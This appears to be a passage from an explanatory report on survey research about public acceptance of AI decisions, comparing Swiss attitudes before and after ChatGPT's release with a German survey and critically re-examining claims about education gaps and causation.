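Students and teachers may judge the use of ChatGPT differently. *ChatGPT for Academic Purposes*, a survey of healthcare students in Malaysia, cites research in which students increasingly favoured using ChatGPT while educators tended to see its use as plagiarism. Fairness also concerns whether ChatGPT makes education as a whole more or less equal. *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* surveyed students and educators in Brazil, India, Japan, the UK and the US, with separate questions on ethics and inequality. Separate questions are sensible because a person may think that handing in ChatGPT's text is dishonest and also that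 ChatGPT helps students who can't afford a tutor.

### Did the Swiss become less accepting of AI?

Baumann and colleagues measured acceptance of AI decisions before and after ChatGPT's release. They surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both samples had quotas for age, gender and language region, and the researchers weighted the main results for education and political orientation as well.

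Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a person's liability insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing job applicants to interview
- ending a medical treatment
- releasing a prisoner

The questions do not mention fairness. They are closest to asking whether a decision made by AI is just, but people may also have been thinking about accuracy or safety. The table shows the share of people who gave each answer, averaged across the seven decisions.

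| Answer | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of answers on the unacceptable side rose from 47% to 52%, and the strongest objection became more common. Coding the answers from 1 to 5 and leaving out "don't know" shows a clear but moderate fall in the average, from 2.77 to 2.60.

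The researchers also asked who should make each decision. The share of answers favouring humans alone, without AI, rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Support for AI deciding with a human checking fell from 30.0% to 26.1%. The most common answer in both years was that a human should decide with advice from AI (42.1%, then 40.6%). Few people wanted AI to decide alone (7.9%, then 6.7%).

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the seven decisions became significantly less acceptable. The number is four in the caption of the figure that shows the tests, but five in the main text. People wanted significantly more human control over five decisions, so the main text may give that number by mistake. Four is the safer number because it comes from the caption that describes the tests.

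Age made little difference to acceptance in 2023. In 2022, people aged 40 to 64 were 0.23 points less accepting than people under 40, after adjusting for education and other characteristics. In 2023 the difference was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. People aged 65 and over did not differ detectably from people under 40 in either year.

### Did the education gap widen?

Baumann and colleagues conclude that the gap in acceptance between education groups widened. After adjustment, people with a university degree were more accepting than people with advanced education below university level by 0.042 points in 2022 and 0.148 points in 2023. Only the 2023 gap is statistically significant, but this does not mean that the change between the two years is significant.

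The change is 0.148 − 0.042, or 0.106 points. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.067 and 0.058, so the standard error of the change is

√(0.067² + 0.058²) ≈ 0.089.

The change is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 23% of the time.

The results for individual decisions, in the paper's appendix, are somewhat stronger. Each gap is the difference in acceptance between university graduates and people with only general education, such as compulsory school or a basic apprenticeship. It is positive when graduates were more accepting.

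| Decision | Gap in 2022 | Gap in 2023 | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| Insurance premium | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| Ending a treatment | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| Fake news | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner release | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Job interviews | 0.26 | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

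The gap widened for six of the seven decisions, but the same people answered all seven questions, so the six results are not independent. The largest change is about two standard errors. Even if no gap had really changed, seven independent results would have a 29% chance of including at least one change that large.

The answers about human control support the claim less. People with only general education wanted more human control than graduates did. This gap grew for four decisions but shrank for the other three, including job interviews and fake news. The education gap may well have widened for loans, insurance and diagnosis, but there is no good evidence that it widened in general.

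### Did ChatGPT cause the change?

The fall in overall acceptance is better established than the wider education gap, but the survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the drop. The researchers interviewed different people each year, so they could not tell whether anyone changed their mind after using or reading about ChatGPT. Even after weighting, the people who agreed to take part in 2023 may have been more sceptical for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

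Two surveys also cannot show whether acceptance was already falling before ChatGPT's release. Everyone in Switzerland lived through the same 17 months, so there is no comparison group that ChatGPT did not reach. Another event during that time, such as a scandal about a different kind of AI, could have had the same effect.

Differences between language regions suggest that ChatGPT's release does not fully explain the change in opinion. The share who wanted only humans to decide whether to end a medical treatment rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. In the regression results, this difference is more than three standard errors, far stronger than any change in the education gap. ChatGPT was new to both groups, so something else must have differed between them, unless the samples of French speakers were unusual.

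Baumann and colleagues suggest that the media in the two regions may have covered AI differently. The share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled during the boom, and many people who had never tried ChatGPT will have read about its mistakes. But the researchers did not analyse the articles' content, and they acknowledge that their study does not identify the cause.

The fall may also partly reflect a change in what people pictured when they heard "AI". Both questionnaires explained the term with examples such as Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, none of which is a chatbot like ChatGPT. But some people in 2023 may still have thought of ChatGPT and doubted that a program known for making things up should diagnose patients.

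### Why did a German survey find more favourable attitudes?

Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *Attitudes, experiences, and usage intentions of artificial intelligence* that Germans were mildly favourable to AI. They invited 4,000 members of a panel recruited at random by telephone and analysed answers from 1,098 adults. The average attitude was 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. This equals 3.48 on the Swiss scale, which runs one point higher, and is almost 0.9 points above the Swiss average in 2023.

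Sampling and national differences may account for some of this, but the surveys also asked very different questions. The German survey asked about general attitudes to AI in work, health care and education. The Swiss survey asked whether AI should make particular decisions, several of which could seriously harm a person. Someone can approve of hospitals using AI and still object strongly to a computer deciding to end a patient's treatment.

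In 2023, 52% of Swiss answers rated a decision by AI as unacceptable. But when the same people were asked who should make these decisions, 73% of their answers gave AI some role, usually as an adviser or under human supervision. A survey that asked only about AI's involvement would have made the Swiss look much more accepting.

Gnambs and colleagues also found less favourable attitudes when they asked about specific uses of AI at work, which included helping to select employees. Among people with jobs, the average was 2.07 for specific uses and 2.38 for AI at work in general. They found no such difference for health care or education, where the examples included health apps and learning materials. These are much less threatening than most of the Swiss decisions.

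Answers also depend on whether a question is about thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Germans' average scores for AI were 2.81 for thoughts, 2.33 for feelings and 2.29 for behaviour. Their intentions to use specific kinds of AI scored lower still, between 1.66 and 1.77, below the midpoint. They therefore favoured AI in principle but were reluctant to use it themselves.

Differences by age and education were small. People qualified to enter higher education rated AI at work 0.12 points higher than others, but the two groups did not differ detectably in their general attitudes to AI in health care or education. Younger people were more willing to use AI in health care and education, but only by about 0.05 points for every ten years of age, or 0.2 points between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

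The education gap was larger in Switzerland. In 2023, graduates were on average about 0.3 points more accepting across the seven decisions than people with only general education, and the gap reached 0.5 points for loans. The German survey used only two education groups, which tends to hide differences between the extremes. People with less education may also have more reason to fear that an automated system will refuse them a loan, and a general question about AI at work or in schools would not bring that worry to mind.
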